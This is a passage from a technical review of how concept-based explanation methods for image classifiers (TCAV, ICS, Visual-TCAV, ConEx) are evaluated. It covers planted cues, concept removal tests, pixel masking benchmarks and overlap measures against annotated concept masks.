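A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a layer represents colour and orientation as two perpendicular directions of equal size, and the network uses only orientation. If 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars are red, then 60% of green bars are vertical, compared with 40% of red bars. The difference of means for "green" is $(1, 0.2)$, where the second number is the unwanted orientation component. This vector's cosine with the orientation direction is 0.20. With the maximum-entropy baseline, the contribution for a confident prediction is the squared cosine times 0.5, or about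 2 percentage points. However, the sensitivity is positive for every image, so the TCAV score would be 1.

With shares of 90% and 10%, the vector becomes $(1, 0.8)$, its cosine is 0.62, and colour receives about 20 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained a network on bars with these shares and found that it still did not use colour. Weak correlations should therefore affect ICS much less than TCAV, but strong ones could distort its results too. Balancing the two cues in the example pictures would remove the problem, even if the network's training data were biased.

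### Pasted objects and the model contrast score

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a more realistic dataset by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them into scenes. It has 10 kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and 10 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each kind of object appears 1,000 times in each kind of scene, for a total of 100,000 images. They trained one network on these images to name the object and another to name the scene.

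Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, but did not lower the scene network's accuracy. Greying out the scenes reduced the scene network's accuracy to 9.8% and did not harm the object network. "Dog" should therefore matter a great deal to the object network and very little to the scene network.

The model contrast score measures whether an explanation method finds this difference. It is the importance that the method gives to concept $C$ in the network that needs it, $f_1$, minus the importance it gives in the network that does not, $f_2$:

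$$\text{MCS}_C = G_C(f_1) - G_C(f_2) .$$

Here $G_C$ is an average over correctly classified images, so the networks' mistakes do not count against the method. Schrouff and colleagues use a stricter version, in which $G_C(f_2)$ is the concept's highest score for any of the second network's classes. If "dog" scores 0.80 for the class "dog" in the object network and its highest score for any scene in the scene network is 0.05, the contrast is 0.75.

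Yang and Kim found that TCAV had the highest contrast of the methods they compared, ahead of Grad-CAM and several other saliency methods. They also trained ten scene networks, with dogs in anywhere from one to all ten scene classes. Dogs become less useful for recognizing bamboo forests as they appear in more of the other classes. Removing them lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when dogs appeared only in that class, and from 95% to 93% when they appeared in all ten. TCAV's contrast followed the dogs' declining usefulness more closely than any other method's did.

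Schrouff and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about TCAV, partly because they interpret its contrast differently. TCAV should give a score of 1 in the network that uses the concept and a neutral score of 0.5 in the network that ignores it, so the correct contrast is 0.5. A contrast of 1 requires a score of 0 in the network that ignores the concept, which would wrongly imply that the concept consistently counts against the class. Yang and Kim treat a higher contrast as better, so they would count this error as a success.

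When Schrouff and colleagues recomputed the CAVs from resampled examples, the TCAV scores of irrelevant concepts often jumped between 0 and 1. The table gives the range of median contrasts for three objects and three scenes in ResNet50. For ICS, a contrast should be positive and as large as possible.

| Layer | TCAV | ICS, concept-forgetting baseline | ICS, black image | ICS, maximum-entropy baseline |
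|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 1,024 channels | 0.37–0.70 | 0.06–0.53 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00 |
| Convolutional, 2,048 channels | 0.00–1.00 | 0.48–0.75 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.00 |
| Final layer | 0.00–1.00 | 0.73–0.92 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.03–0.06 |

In the final layer, ICS gave a positive contrast for all six concepts with every baseline. But for the same network and concepts, the size of the contrast ranged from about 0.05 to about 0.8 depending on the baseline. An ICS score of 0.05 could therefore be strong or negligible, and an analyst can only judge it against other scores computed with the same baseline.

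In the concept-forgetting results, the irrelevant concept scored at most 0.27, because scores with this baseline cannot exceed 1 and the contrast was at least 0.73. So not every direction looked relevant, although $\lambda = 100$ was large enough to make that a concern.

ICS did worse in the earlier layer, so its advantage in this experiment is mostly in deep layers. For the three objects, its contrast with the concept-forgetting baseline in the earlier layer was below 0.10, and the confidence intervals included zero. TCAV's medians were closest to the correct 0.5 in that layer, although its intervals were wide.

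A model contrast score is also an average over many images. A method could score well and still misjudge, for two photographs of dogs, which prediction depends more on the dog.

### Too few examples

Schrouff and colleagues suspected that the small scores in earlier layers came from poor CAVs. With few examples and many activations, many directions separate the two sets of pictures, and most are far from the concept's true direction. To test this, they reduced the number of examples per activation on the bars data from 30 to 0.1, and the model contrast score fell from 45% to 15%.

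CAVs for real networks are usually trained on far fewer examples per activation. ResNet50's last convolutional layer has 100,352 activations, so 100 example pictures provide about 0.001 examples per activation. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a CAV that is mostly noise will give almost any concept a contribution near zero.

This makes a low ICS score ambiguous, because the network may not use the concept or the CAV may be poor. Checking that the CAV separates new pictures well does not show which is true. A more useful control is to score a concept that the network almost certainly relies on. If the concept "zebra" gets a near-zero score for the class "zebra", the analyst should also distrust the other scores from that layer.

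Schrouff and colleagues enlarged the example sets with flipped copies and copies with altered image contrast, brightness and colour. This raised the contrast in most layers, especially the deeper ones, with the concept-forgetting baseline, but helped only slightly with a black image as the baseline. Other ways of regularising the classifier did not increase the scores.

### Letter tags

De Santis and colleagues tested *Visual-TCAV* with a cue that competes with the object, following an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and varied how often the caption matched the picture. They then used each network's accuracy on images without captions to estimate how much it relied on them.

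The newer version uses tags, which are letters in coloured squares of random size and position. Zebras get a "Z", taxis a "T" and cucumbers a "C". De Santis and colleagues trained five networks, on datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the images had tags. They gave each network 200 wrongly tagged images per class: taxis with a "Z", cucumbers with a "T" and zebras with a "C". If accuracy stays high on these images, the object matters more than the tag and should have the higher contribution, whereas the tag should have the higher contribution if accuracy collapses.

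Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, which the networks mostly misclassified as taxis because of the "T". The contributions of the cucumber and the zebra fell along with accuracy, while those of the "T" and the "C" rose. For taxis, both accuracy and the contribution of the taxi itself stayed high in every network except the one trained only on tagged images.

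The "Z" tag is the most informative case because the network trained only on tagged images did not use it. That network predicted "zebra" whenever it detected neither a "C" nor a "T". *Visual-TCAV* correctly gave the "Z" a contribution near zero, and Grad-CAM and integrated gradients did not highlight it either.

This case also shows why accuracy on wrongly tagged images is only an approximate ground truth. A wrong tag adds a misleading cue and also removes the correct one. Taxis with a "Z" have neither a "C" nor a "T", so this network classifies them as zebras and its accuracy on taxis collapses. The missing "T" causes the error, but by the rule above, the "Z" should have a higher contribution than the taxi. De Santis and colleagues found the cause only by checking how the network classified images without tags.

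Accuracy also shows only which of two cues determines the prediction when they conflict. A network that relies 55% on the object and one that relies 95% on it might both classify every wrongly tagged image correctly. The experiment therefore supports the order of the contributions and the direction in which they change, but not their exact size.

TCAV did worse on the same networks. For the network trained without tags, it correctly gave high scores to the objects and neutral or negative scores to the tags. For the other four, it gave high scores to both cues, even where accuracy showed that one had become far more important. This happens because TCAV counts the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their sizes. Its scores are still valid as statements about sensitivity, since most of these networks had probably learned both cues, but they do not show which cue decides the outcome.

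For the "T" vector, De Santis and colleagues compared images that had a "T" with negative examples that had one of the other tags, so that the vector would represent this tag and not tags in general. An analyst who suspects a shortcut but doesn't know what it is cannot match the negative examples this well, and will probably get a less precise vector.

### How stable the *Visual-TCAV* contributions are

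The choice of baseline changed the ICS contrast more than tenfold, but it had little effect on the contributions computed by *Visual-TCAV*. De Santis and colleagues replaced their baseline of all-zero feature maps with the average feature maps of random images, and then with random noise on a matching scale. They tested five pairs of concept and class, such as "striped" and "zebra", in three networks and seven layers. The contributions changed by only 0.009 to 0.027 on average, depending on the network and the baseline. The order of the images by contribution hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

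Part of this stability comes from *Visual-TCAV* rescaling the positive shares, which hides any change in their total. The test also ranks images by one concept at a time, so it does not show whether a new baseline would reverse the order of two concepts within one image, as happened with ICS in the worked example of the zoo zebra.

The number of example pictures had little effect on the result. De Santis and colleagues began with 120 pictures for "striped" and 75 for "steeple", drew smaller random subsets 50 times, and recomputed the average contribution over 50 test images. With 30 pictures, the result differed from the original by less than 0.01 on average, and even 5 pictures gave a rough estimate.

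This seems to contradict the steep fall Schrouff and colleagues found, but the vectors are very different. A pooled CAV for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 weights instead of 100,352, and a difference of means varies less than a trained classifier. The bars experiment also compared scores with a known truth, while the *Visual-TCAV* experiment compared them with the result from a larger set of the same pictures. If all 120 striped pictures share a misleading background, a subset of 30 will reproduce the error.

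The integration path can have far fewer points than the 300 that De Santis and colleagues used. With 20 points, the contributions changed by less than 0.002 on average, and the time for one concept-class pair in VGG16 fell from 16 minutes to two and a half.

### Removing a concept from the activations

Removal tests work on ordinary networks, whereas planted cues require specially trained ones. Removing an important concept should lower the output more than removing an unimportant one. The main difficulty, as Yang and Kim point out, is that accuracy can fall because the altered image is strange and not because the missing part was important. Concept maps made by covering patches have the same problem. Retraining on such images avoids this problem but produces a different network from the one being explained.

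De Santis and colleagues remove concepts from a layer's activations and leave the pixels alone. Their test, C-Deletion, starts by measuring how far the activations at each position point along the pooled CAV, $p$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{F_{ij} \cdot p}{\lVert p \rVert^2} .$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the list of channel activations at position $(i, j)$. The same calculation on the negative example images gives an average level, $\beta$. Only the excess over that level counts as the concept:

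$$D_{ij} = \text{ReLU}(\alpha_{ij} - \beta) \, p .$$

The test subtracts $D$ from the activations $F$ in steps of 10%, so the activations after removing a fraction $t$ are $F - tD$. After each step, the rest of the network computes the logit, $z(t)$. The area under the curve of $z(t)$, $A_{\text{del}}$, is small if the logit falls quickly and far.

De Santis and colleagues ran the test on 49 concept-class pairs, with 200 images per pair, in the last layer of three networks for everyday photographs and one for celebrity faces. They ranked each class's concepts by their *Visual-TCAV* contribution. If the contributions are right, the top-ranked concept should have the smallest area.

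| Network | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 14.23 | 18.37 | 18.87 | 1.00 |
| InceptionV3 | 11.00 | 12.10 | 12.96 | 0.75 |
| VGG16 | 9.68 | 10.32 | 10.75 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50V2, faces | 5.87 | 8.70 | (two concepts only) | 1.00 |

On average, the concepts are in the expected order in all four networks, and in three of them this holds for every class. However, each correlation covers only two or three concepts, and three concepts in random order would match the expected order one time in six.

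C-Insertion, the companion test, starts with the concept removed and puts it back. It passes through exactly the same activations in reverse, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge, so it is not independent confirmation. Its area measures the logit's gain over the starting point, and a short calculation relates it to the deletion area:

$$A_{\text{ins}} = \int_0^1 \big( z(1 - t) - z(1) \big) \, dt = A_{\text{del}} - z(1) .$$

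The insertion areas are still useful because subtracting them from the deletion areas gives the logit after complete removal. For ResNet50V2, the insertion areas are 4.23, 0.49 and 0.02, which gives final logits of 10.00, 17.88 and 18.85. Removing the top-ranked concept therefore had a very large effect, while removing either of the others had little.

C-Deletion does not show that the CAV represents the concept it is named after. The test subtracts the same vector that was used to compute the contribution, so any error in the vector affects both. If the vector for "striped" encodes black-and-white colouring instead, subtracting it will still lower the "zebra" logit, and the test will seem to confirm that stripes are important.

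Removing a strongly present concept also takes out more activation than removing a faint one, and removing more activation tends to disturb the output more, whatever that activation represents. De Santis and colleagues compare the concepts only with one another, not with random directions.

In layers that end with ReLU, activations cannot be negative, so the test sets any negative result to zero. This can also produce a drop in the logit that has nothing to do with the concept. In the earlier example of narrow and broad stripes, the activations were 3 and 1, the weights for "zebra" were 2 and −2, and the CAV weighted both channels equally. The logit of 4 did not depend on how striped the image was. If $\beta$ is zero, C-Deletion subtracts up to 2 from each channel. Halfway through, the activations are 2 and 0 and the logit is still 4. After that, the second channel stays at 0 while the first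 falls to 1, so the logit drops to 2. The early part of a deletion curve is therefore more reliable than the end.

The ranks come from contributions averaged over a class, so the test supports *Visual-TCAV* as a way to order concepts for the class "zebra" as a whole. Testing the contributions to single predictions in the same way would require a separate ranking for each image.

### Covering pixels and concept regions

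Elisha and colleagues test *ConEx* by covering parts of the image. In pixel deletion, they cover the pixels in order of their brightness in the heatmap and record the class probability as they go. In pixel insertion, they start from a covered image and reveal the brightest pixels first. A good heatmap gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. The table shows some of the results for ResNet50 on everyday photographs.

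| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| *ConEx* | 59.11 | 8.49 |
| Integrated Iterated Attributions | 58.03 | 9.53 |
| Score-CAM | 56.92 | 11.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 |
| RISE | 53.96 | 13.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.12 | 11.54 |

*ConEx* had the best scores in all nine combinations of three datasets and three networks, even though it assembles its heatmaps from named concepts, while saliency methods can highlight any pixel. Its lead over Integrated Iterated Attributions, the closest saliency method, was 0.5 to 1.3 points for insertion and 0.4 to 1.4 points for deletion.

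However, the pixel deletion test closely resembles the method. *ConEx* weights each concept by blacking out its region and measuring how much the class probability falls, and pixel deletion measures much the same thing. This gives *ConEx* an advantage over Grad-CAM, which does not make this measurement. The advantage does not guarantee a good result, since RISE also builds its heatmaps by masking and scored lower than Grad-CAM here.

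Elisha and colleagues repeated the experiments with noise, blur and patches from other images in place of black. The ranking stayed the same, and the differences between methods varied by less than 2%. This suggests that the choice of filling matters little, but the experiments still use masking both to set the weights and to test them.

The other experiments in *ConEx* show that the concept maps and masking weights together clearly improve a heatmap, but they do not separate the effect of the weights. With Grad-CAM in place of layer-wise relevance propagation, *ConEx* had an insertion score of 58.68, compared with 54.92 for Grad-CAM alone. With SHAP, a saliency method that scored poorly alone, the score rose from 47.54 to 56.99. A version of *ConEx* with equal weights for all concepts would show how much of the improvement comes from the concepts.

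To compare ways of making concept vectors, Elisha and colleagues kept the rest of *ConEx* and swapped in vectors made by *Visual-TCAV*'s method, which uses whole pictures instead of outlined segments. Insertion fell from 59.21 to 56.98, and deletion rose from 8.34 to 10.61. Both scores were also worse than with vectors from the other three methods they tried. This suggests that background in the example pictures harms the vectors. The experiment does not test *Visual-TCAV*'s contributions, because *ConEx* computed those in its own way. Elisha and colleagues say a direct comparison would be unfair because *Visual-TCAV* explains one concept at a time, and no single concept should account for a whole prediction.

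Elisha and colleagues also covered and revealed whole concept regions in order of importance, in 1,000 images from 100 classes. They compared *ConEx* with ACE, ICE and MCD, which discover unnamed concepts automatically. For ResNet50, *ConEx* scored 51.20 for concept insertion and 8.74 for concept deletion, while MCD, the next best, scored 48.16 and 9.56. ACE scored 44.89 and 10.82, but it has no importance scores for single images, so they ordered its concepts by their TCAV scores. ACE's weaker result may be due as much to these class-level scores as to its concepts.

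None of these tests checks whether a vector represents the concept it is named after. Elisha and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between each vector and the activations of new segments that show the concept. Vectors made from segments averaged 0.68, compared with 0.59 for vectors made from whole images. But the same segmentation model outlined both the training and test segments. If it mislabels a bird's throat as its beak, it will probably do so in both sets, and the vector will still score well.

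### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* is a benchmark of computer-generated birds, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The software can redraw a bird with any one of these parts left out, which avoids the unnatural look of blacked-out images. Elisha and colleagues tested *ConEx* on 500 images from 50 classes, using the five parts as concepts.

| Measure | *ConEx* | Best other method |
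|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Correctness | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Contrastivity | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Completeness combines several checks, such as whether the prediction stays the same when only the parts marked as important remain, and whether it changes when those parts are removed. Contrastivity uses pairs of classes that each share different parts with the bird in the image, and measures how often the heatmap for each class gives more importance to that class's own parts. Random heatmaps would score about 0.5, so 0.92 is a strong result.

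Correctness is closest to the question of how much each concept contributed. For each image, it takes the rank correlation $\rho$ between the importance of the five parts and the fall in the logit when each part is missing. It then rescales the average, $\bar{\rho}$, to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1 + \bar{\rho}}{2} .$$

A score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation, and the 0.64 for *ConEx* corresponds to an average correlation of 0.28. That is the best of the six methods compared, but the importance assigned to a part is still only weakly correlated with its measured effect.

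The conditions also favoured *ConEx*. Its concepts were exactly the parts that the benchmark scores, while the other methods had no information about parts. It had also already measured the effect of blacking out each concept's region. One possible reason for the low correlation is that this region includes everything brighter than the concept map's average, which on a coarse grid can extend well beyond a beak or an eye. The weight for "beak" may then partly reflect the head around it.

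## Comparing maps with annotated concept locations

A concept map for "striped" should be bright on the stripes and dark elsewhere. Researchers can check this against a ground-truth mask, which marks the pixels where the concept is present. A mismatch has three possible causes: the network may not detect the concept, the CAV may represent something that often appears with the concept, or the map may put the evidence in the wrong place. Researchers cannot identify the cause from one overlap score, but some experiments help by changing only the map, the vector or the network.

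### Measures of overlap

The standard measures compare two regions, so an analyst first turns the heatmap into a region by keeping only the positions above a threshold. If $R$ is that region and $G$ is the mask, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|R \cup G|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|R|} .$$

Recall is the share of the concept that the region covers, and precision is the share of the region that lies on the concept. Intersection over union (IoU) falls if either falls.

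Soft IoU needs no threshold. It uses the map's values $\hat{M}_{ij}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a mask $m_{ij}$ that is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{soft IoU} = \frac{\sum \hat{M}_{ij} m_{ij}}{\sum (\hat{M}_{ij} + m_{ij} - \hat{M}_{ij} m_{ij})} .$$

The in-mask share is the part of the map's positive values that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum m_{ij} M^{+}_{ij}}{\sum M^{+}_{ij}} .$$

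The 2 × 2 map from the exact split of the concept score has two positive values, 1.75 at the top left and 0.75 at the bottom left. If the mask covers only the top-left cell, the in-mask share is 1.75 / 2.5 = 0.70. The table compares this mask with one that covers the whole top row. We divide the map by its highest value for soft IoU and keep every positive cell for the other region measures.

| Measure | Mask: top-left cell | Mask: top row |
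|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft IoU | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| In-mask share | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| In-mask share of an evenly bright map | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The in-mask share is 0.70 for both masks, although the map misses half of the larger one. The last row gives the chance level, which is the share for a map with the same value everywhere. This equals the fraction of the image that the mask covers, so 0.70 is a much better result for the small mask than for the large one. The in-mask share also ignores the map's overall brightness, so a faint map and a bright one with the same pattern get the same share.

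### The same vectors with different maps

Lucieri and colleagues built an artificial dataset, the Simple Concept DataBase (SCDB), to test localization where concepts overlap. Each image imitates a photograph of a skin lesion. A large coloured shape on a black background stands for the lesion, and smaller shapes inside it, such as stars and ellipses, stand for the signs of disease. The small shapes are semi-transparent and can overlap. Their combinations determine the class. For example, a hexagon with a star indicates one class, and a pentagon with a tripod indicates the other. Crosses and lines appear at random inside the lesion, and other random shapes lie outside it as distractions.

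The dataset has masks for ten concepts, each the smallest circle that encloses the shape. Lucieri and colleagues turned each map into a region by keeping its brightest 2% of pixels. Maps made by covering patches of the image had an average recall of 68%, compared with 38% for SmoothGrad-squared and 36% for VarGrad, the two gradient methods. A random 2% of the pixels would have a recall of about 2%. For most of the concepts that matter to the classes, the maps made by covering patches had a recall above 80%.

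The three mapping methods were applied to the same concept classifiers, so the gap between 68% and 38% must come from the methods. For some concepts, the gradient maps failed on almost every image.

The best IoU, also from covered patches, was only 26%. Much of the shortfall comes from the fixed cut. The region always covers 2% of the image, whatever the size of the concept, which puts a ceiling on the scores:

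| Mask's share of the image | Highest possible recall | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 25% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% |
| 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 4% | 50% | 50% |

We can estimate SCDB's place in this table. If a single image had a recall of 68% and an IoU of 26%, its mask would cover about 0.9% of the image, and even a perfect map would reach an IoU of only about 44%. This estimate is rough because the recall and IoU are averages over many images, but it suggests that 26% is better than it looks.

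The circular masks further lower the IoU that an accurate map can reach. An equilateral triangle fills 41% of the circle around it, so a map that matched the triangle exactly would have an IoU of 41% with the circular mask. SCDB is therefore better for comparing methods than for judging how precise any of them is.

Lucieri and colleagues also compared three networks. Localization was best in SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex, and they concluded that this network represents the concepts most accurately. They wrote that the accuracy of the concept classifiers supports this conclusion, but their table has the opposite order, with accuracies of 72.8% for SE-ResNeXt-50, 81.1% for ResNet50 and 85.7% for VGG16, the simplest network.

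If the table is correct, both results can still be true. The localization scores include only images that contain the concept, so false alarms on other images lower a classifier's accuracy without affecting its recall. A badly placed decision boundary also causes wrong classifications, but its bias cancels out when a method measures how far the score falls after covering a patch. Good localization therefore does not show that a network reliably distinguishes images with the concept from images without it.

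### A tag that the network had not learned

De Santis and colleagues measured overlap on the photographs with letter tags, using the network trained only on tagged images. They knew each tag's exact position because their software had placed it. They scaled the masks down to each layer's grid so that blur from enlarging the maps would not count as an error. They then averaged the results over the last three convolutional layers.

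With the standard scaling of *Visual-TCAV*, soft IoU was 0.43 for the "C" tag and 0.45 for the "T" tag. A map would score 0.45 if it covered the tag exactly but at only 45% brightness, or if it was fully bright and covered the whole tag plus an extra area slightly larger than the tag.

The balanced squared error, which gives equal weight to errors inside and outside the tag, helps to tell these apart. It was about 0.045 for "C" and 0.043 for "T", while the faint map would have an error of about 0.15. So most of the missing overlap probably comes from brightness around the tags, which matters less to someone who only wants to know roughly where the tag is.

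For the "Z" tag, which this network ignored, soft IoU was 0. The balanced error was 0.49, close to the 0.5 that a completely dark map would have. A dark map is the right output for a concept that the network does not detect, so the zero reflects the network and not a fault in the map. For this reason, De Santis and colleagues leave the "Z" out when they compare ways of scaling the maps:

| How the map's scale is set | Soft IoU, "C" | Soft IoU, "T" |
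|---|---|---|
| Contraharmonic mean of the example maps (standard) | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Maximum of the example maps | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary mean of the example maps | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Each map stretched to its own range | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Stretching each map to its own range scored almost as well as the standard scaling, although it produced bright areas in the maps of photographs without the tag. An evaluation of concept maps therefore needs a second measure for images without the concept, such as the maps' average brightness.

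### Vectors that capture the surroundings

A CAV can separate images well and still represent the wrong thing. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how often this happens, using the 148 objects from their comparison of pooled and position-sensitive vectors. The photographs came from Broden, a collection with object masks. Each object appeared in at least 150 images and covered at least 1% of the image area. They made the CAVs in a late layer of ResNet50 and tested them on 200 new images per object.

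Their most striking experiment makes a CAV for an object from images that do not contain it. For "horse", the steps are:

1. Train an ordinary CAV on images with and without horses.
2. Apply it to further images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second CAV to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both CAVs on the same new images, half of which contain horses.

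Averaged over all 148 objects, the second kind of CAV classified 74% of the test images correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary kind and 50% for guessing. Things that accompany or resemble the object can therefore account for most of the ordinary CAV's advantage over guessing. The 80–95% accuracy that researchers often report for concept classifiers is weak evidence that a vector represents its concept.

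The two vectors also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary CAVs rely heavily on the same accidental features. But some of the similarity follows from the procedure, which selects false positives for their high scores on the first vector. The vectors can also share features because the objects look alike. For example, a false positive for "horse" might show a cow, whose legs and coat resemble a horse's.

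Changing the background gives more direct evidence. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut the objects out of the test images and put them on random backgrounds, the accuracy of ordinary CAVs fell from 83% to 55%. Part of the fall may be because an object pasted onto an unrelated scene is an unusual image. But new backgrounds also shifted the concept score much more than other changes did, relative to how far they moved the activations overall. The change in activations caused by a new background had an average absolute cosine of 0.06 with the CAV, compared with about 0.02 for added noise or the loss of colour and 0.01 for a mirror image. A random direction in a layer of this size would have a cosine of about 0.003.

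The maps highlight particular features, which for "car" were often the wheels and the road beneath them. When the researchers optimised artificial images to match the CAVs, the images for "boat" contained water and those for "horse" contained grass or hay.

### Training a vector on masks

The classifier behind an ordinary CAV receives only a label for each whole image, so it has no reason to prefer the horse to the pasture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained vectors on the masks themselves. At each position, the sum over channels becomes a prediction of whether the object is there:

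$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_c v_{ijc} F_{ijc}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \Big[ m_{ij} \log \sigma(\phi_{ij}) + (1 - m_{ij}) \log\big(1 - \sigma(\phi_{ij})\big) \Big] .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $Z$ is the number of positions. Training lowers the average of this loss over all example images, including those without the object, whose masks are empty. The loss is small if $\phi$ is high inside the mask and low outside it.

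The table gives averages over five runs. The mixed vector is the average of a classifier CAV and a mask-trained one.

| Vector | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | In-mask share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, position-sensitive | 83% | 55% | 0.161 |
| Classifier, pooled | 85% | 57% | 0.186 |
| Difference of means, position-sensitive | 80% | 54% | 0.143 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82% | 54% | 0.155 |
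| Mask-trained, position-sensitive | 63% | 59% | 0.231 |
| Mask-trained, pooled | 73% | 61% | 0.225 |
| Mixed, pooled | 85% | 59% | 0.205 |

These vectors all come from the same network and the maps all use the same formula, so differences in the in-mask share come from the vectors. Pooling raises the share for classifiers and for the difference of means. Training on masks raises it further, as intended, but makes the vector much worse at detecting whether the object is present. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that mask-trained vectors respond more to textures spread evenly over the object, such as shiny metal for "car", while classifiers respond more to distinctive parts such as wheels. The mixed vector seems the best compromise when masks are available, because it matches the pooled classifier's accuracy and has a higher in-mask share.

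The difference of means did worst, although it recovered the true direction better than classifiers in the experiments of Pahde and colleagues. The different kinds of concepts may explain this conflict. Pahde and colleagues compared pairs of images that had the same background and differed only in an artificial feature. Natural objects usually appear in typical surroundings, and averaging preserves everything the example pictures share. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass, the one exception hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it. Consistent with this, classifier CAVs became more accurate as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues added examples, up to 250, while the difference of means did not. For objects with a typical background, a pooled classifier with many varied examples is probably the better choice.

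An in-mask share of 0.161 means that 84% of the positive evidence for an object lies outside the object's mask. Whether this is better than chance depends on the size of the masks. The table shows each share divided by the share an evenly bright map would have, for three possible average mask sizes.

| Average mask size | Classifier, position-sensitive | Classifier, pooled | Mask-trained, position-sensitive |
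|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the image | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 10% of the image | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 20% of the image | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

If the objects covered 5% of the image on average, the ordinary CAVs would concentrate the evidence on them to a useful degree, but if they covered 20%, an evenly bright map would do better. The ranking of the vectors holds either way because the masks are the same for all of them, but the shares alone do not show that any of the maps locates objects well. Studies that use this measure should also report the average mask size.

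### One vector for each image

All of these methods represent a concept by a single direction. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) argue in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* that this is often too simple. A network may represent nearby cars and distant cars differently, and a vector trained on both will average the two representations. The map could then miss a distant car even though the network detects it.

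Their method fits a separate vector to each image. It takes the image's activations and its own mask $m$, and looks for the channel weights whose map comes closest to that mask:

$$v_x = \arg\min_{v} \; \mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_c v_c F_c(x), \; m\Big) .$$

The method enlarges the map to 100 × 100 positions before comparing it with the annotated concept locations. The loss gives more weight to the concept's pixels when the concept is small, so that a dark map cannot score well by matching the background. The result is a pooled vector with one weight per channel.

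Mikriukov and colleagues grouped similar vectors and found separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars in several networks. Vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped in an early layer of DETR, an object detector. Vectors far from all others of the same concept often come from unusual or wrongly labelled images. The average of a cluster can serve as a CAV for that variety of the concept, and its map can locate that variety in new images.

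A vector fitted to one image represents how the concept differs from that image's background. For a cat on a sofa, it may capture whatever distinguishes fur from upholstery, and it may fail for a cat on a lawn. Mikriukov and colleagues treat this dependence on the background as an advantage for finding similar scenes. They also report that the method outlines concepts about as well as earlier methods that fit one vector to a whole dataset.

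In a layer with 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, a vector fitted to a single image can usually reproduce any mask at that resolution, even one drawn around the wrong object, because the fit has 2,048 weights to match only 49 positions. So if this vector reproduces the concept's mask and the ordinary CAV does not, the network may still lack the information, and the CAV may not be at fault. Mikriukov and colleagues expect the simplicity of a linear model to prevent this kind of overfitting, but simplicity is little protection when the weights far outnumber the positions. A fair test of whether the CAV is at fault would also fit vectors to misplaced masks, or apply the fitted vector to a second image of the same kind.

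### Parts of birds

Whole objects are large and often have typical backgrounds. An object's parts are harder to locate because they always appear together. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested CAVs for attributes such as "grey leg" and "blue crown" on bird photographs. The annotations give the centre of each of 12 body parts but no outlines, so they checked whether the centre of the relevant part fell in the brightest region of the map. They could match 89 of the 112 concepts to a part.

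The model was a post-hoc concept bottleneck, which computes an image's concept scores with CAVs and predicts the species from those scores alone, using one weight per concept and species. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight. Each map is a sum of the feature maps, weighted by a pooled CAV. The table shows how often the centre of the part fell in the map's brightest region, for the concept with the largest contribution and for the one with the highest score.

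| Size of the brightest region | Chance | Largest contribution | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 8.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| 1/4 of the image | 25% | 33.4% | 39.2% |
| 1/2 of the image | 50% | 59.0% | 54.5% |

The chance column assumes a region placed at random. Photographers tend to put the bird near the middle of the picture, so a map that was bright only in the middle might also beat the chance figures. The maps therefore contain little information about where the parts are. For example, the map for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the whole bird, and one map for "blue crown" was bright around a leg.

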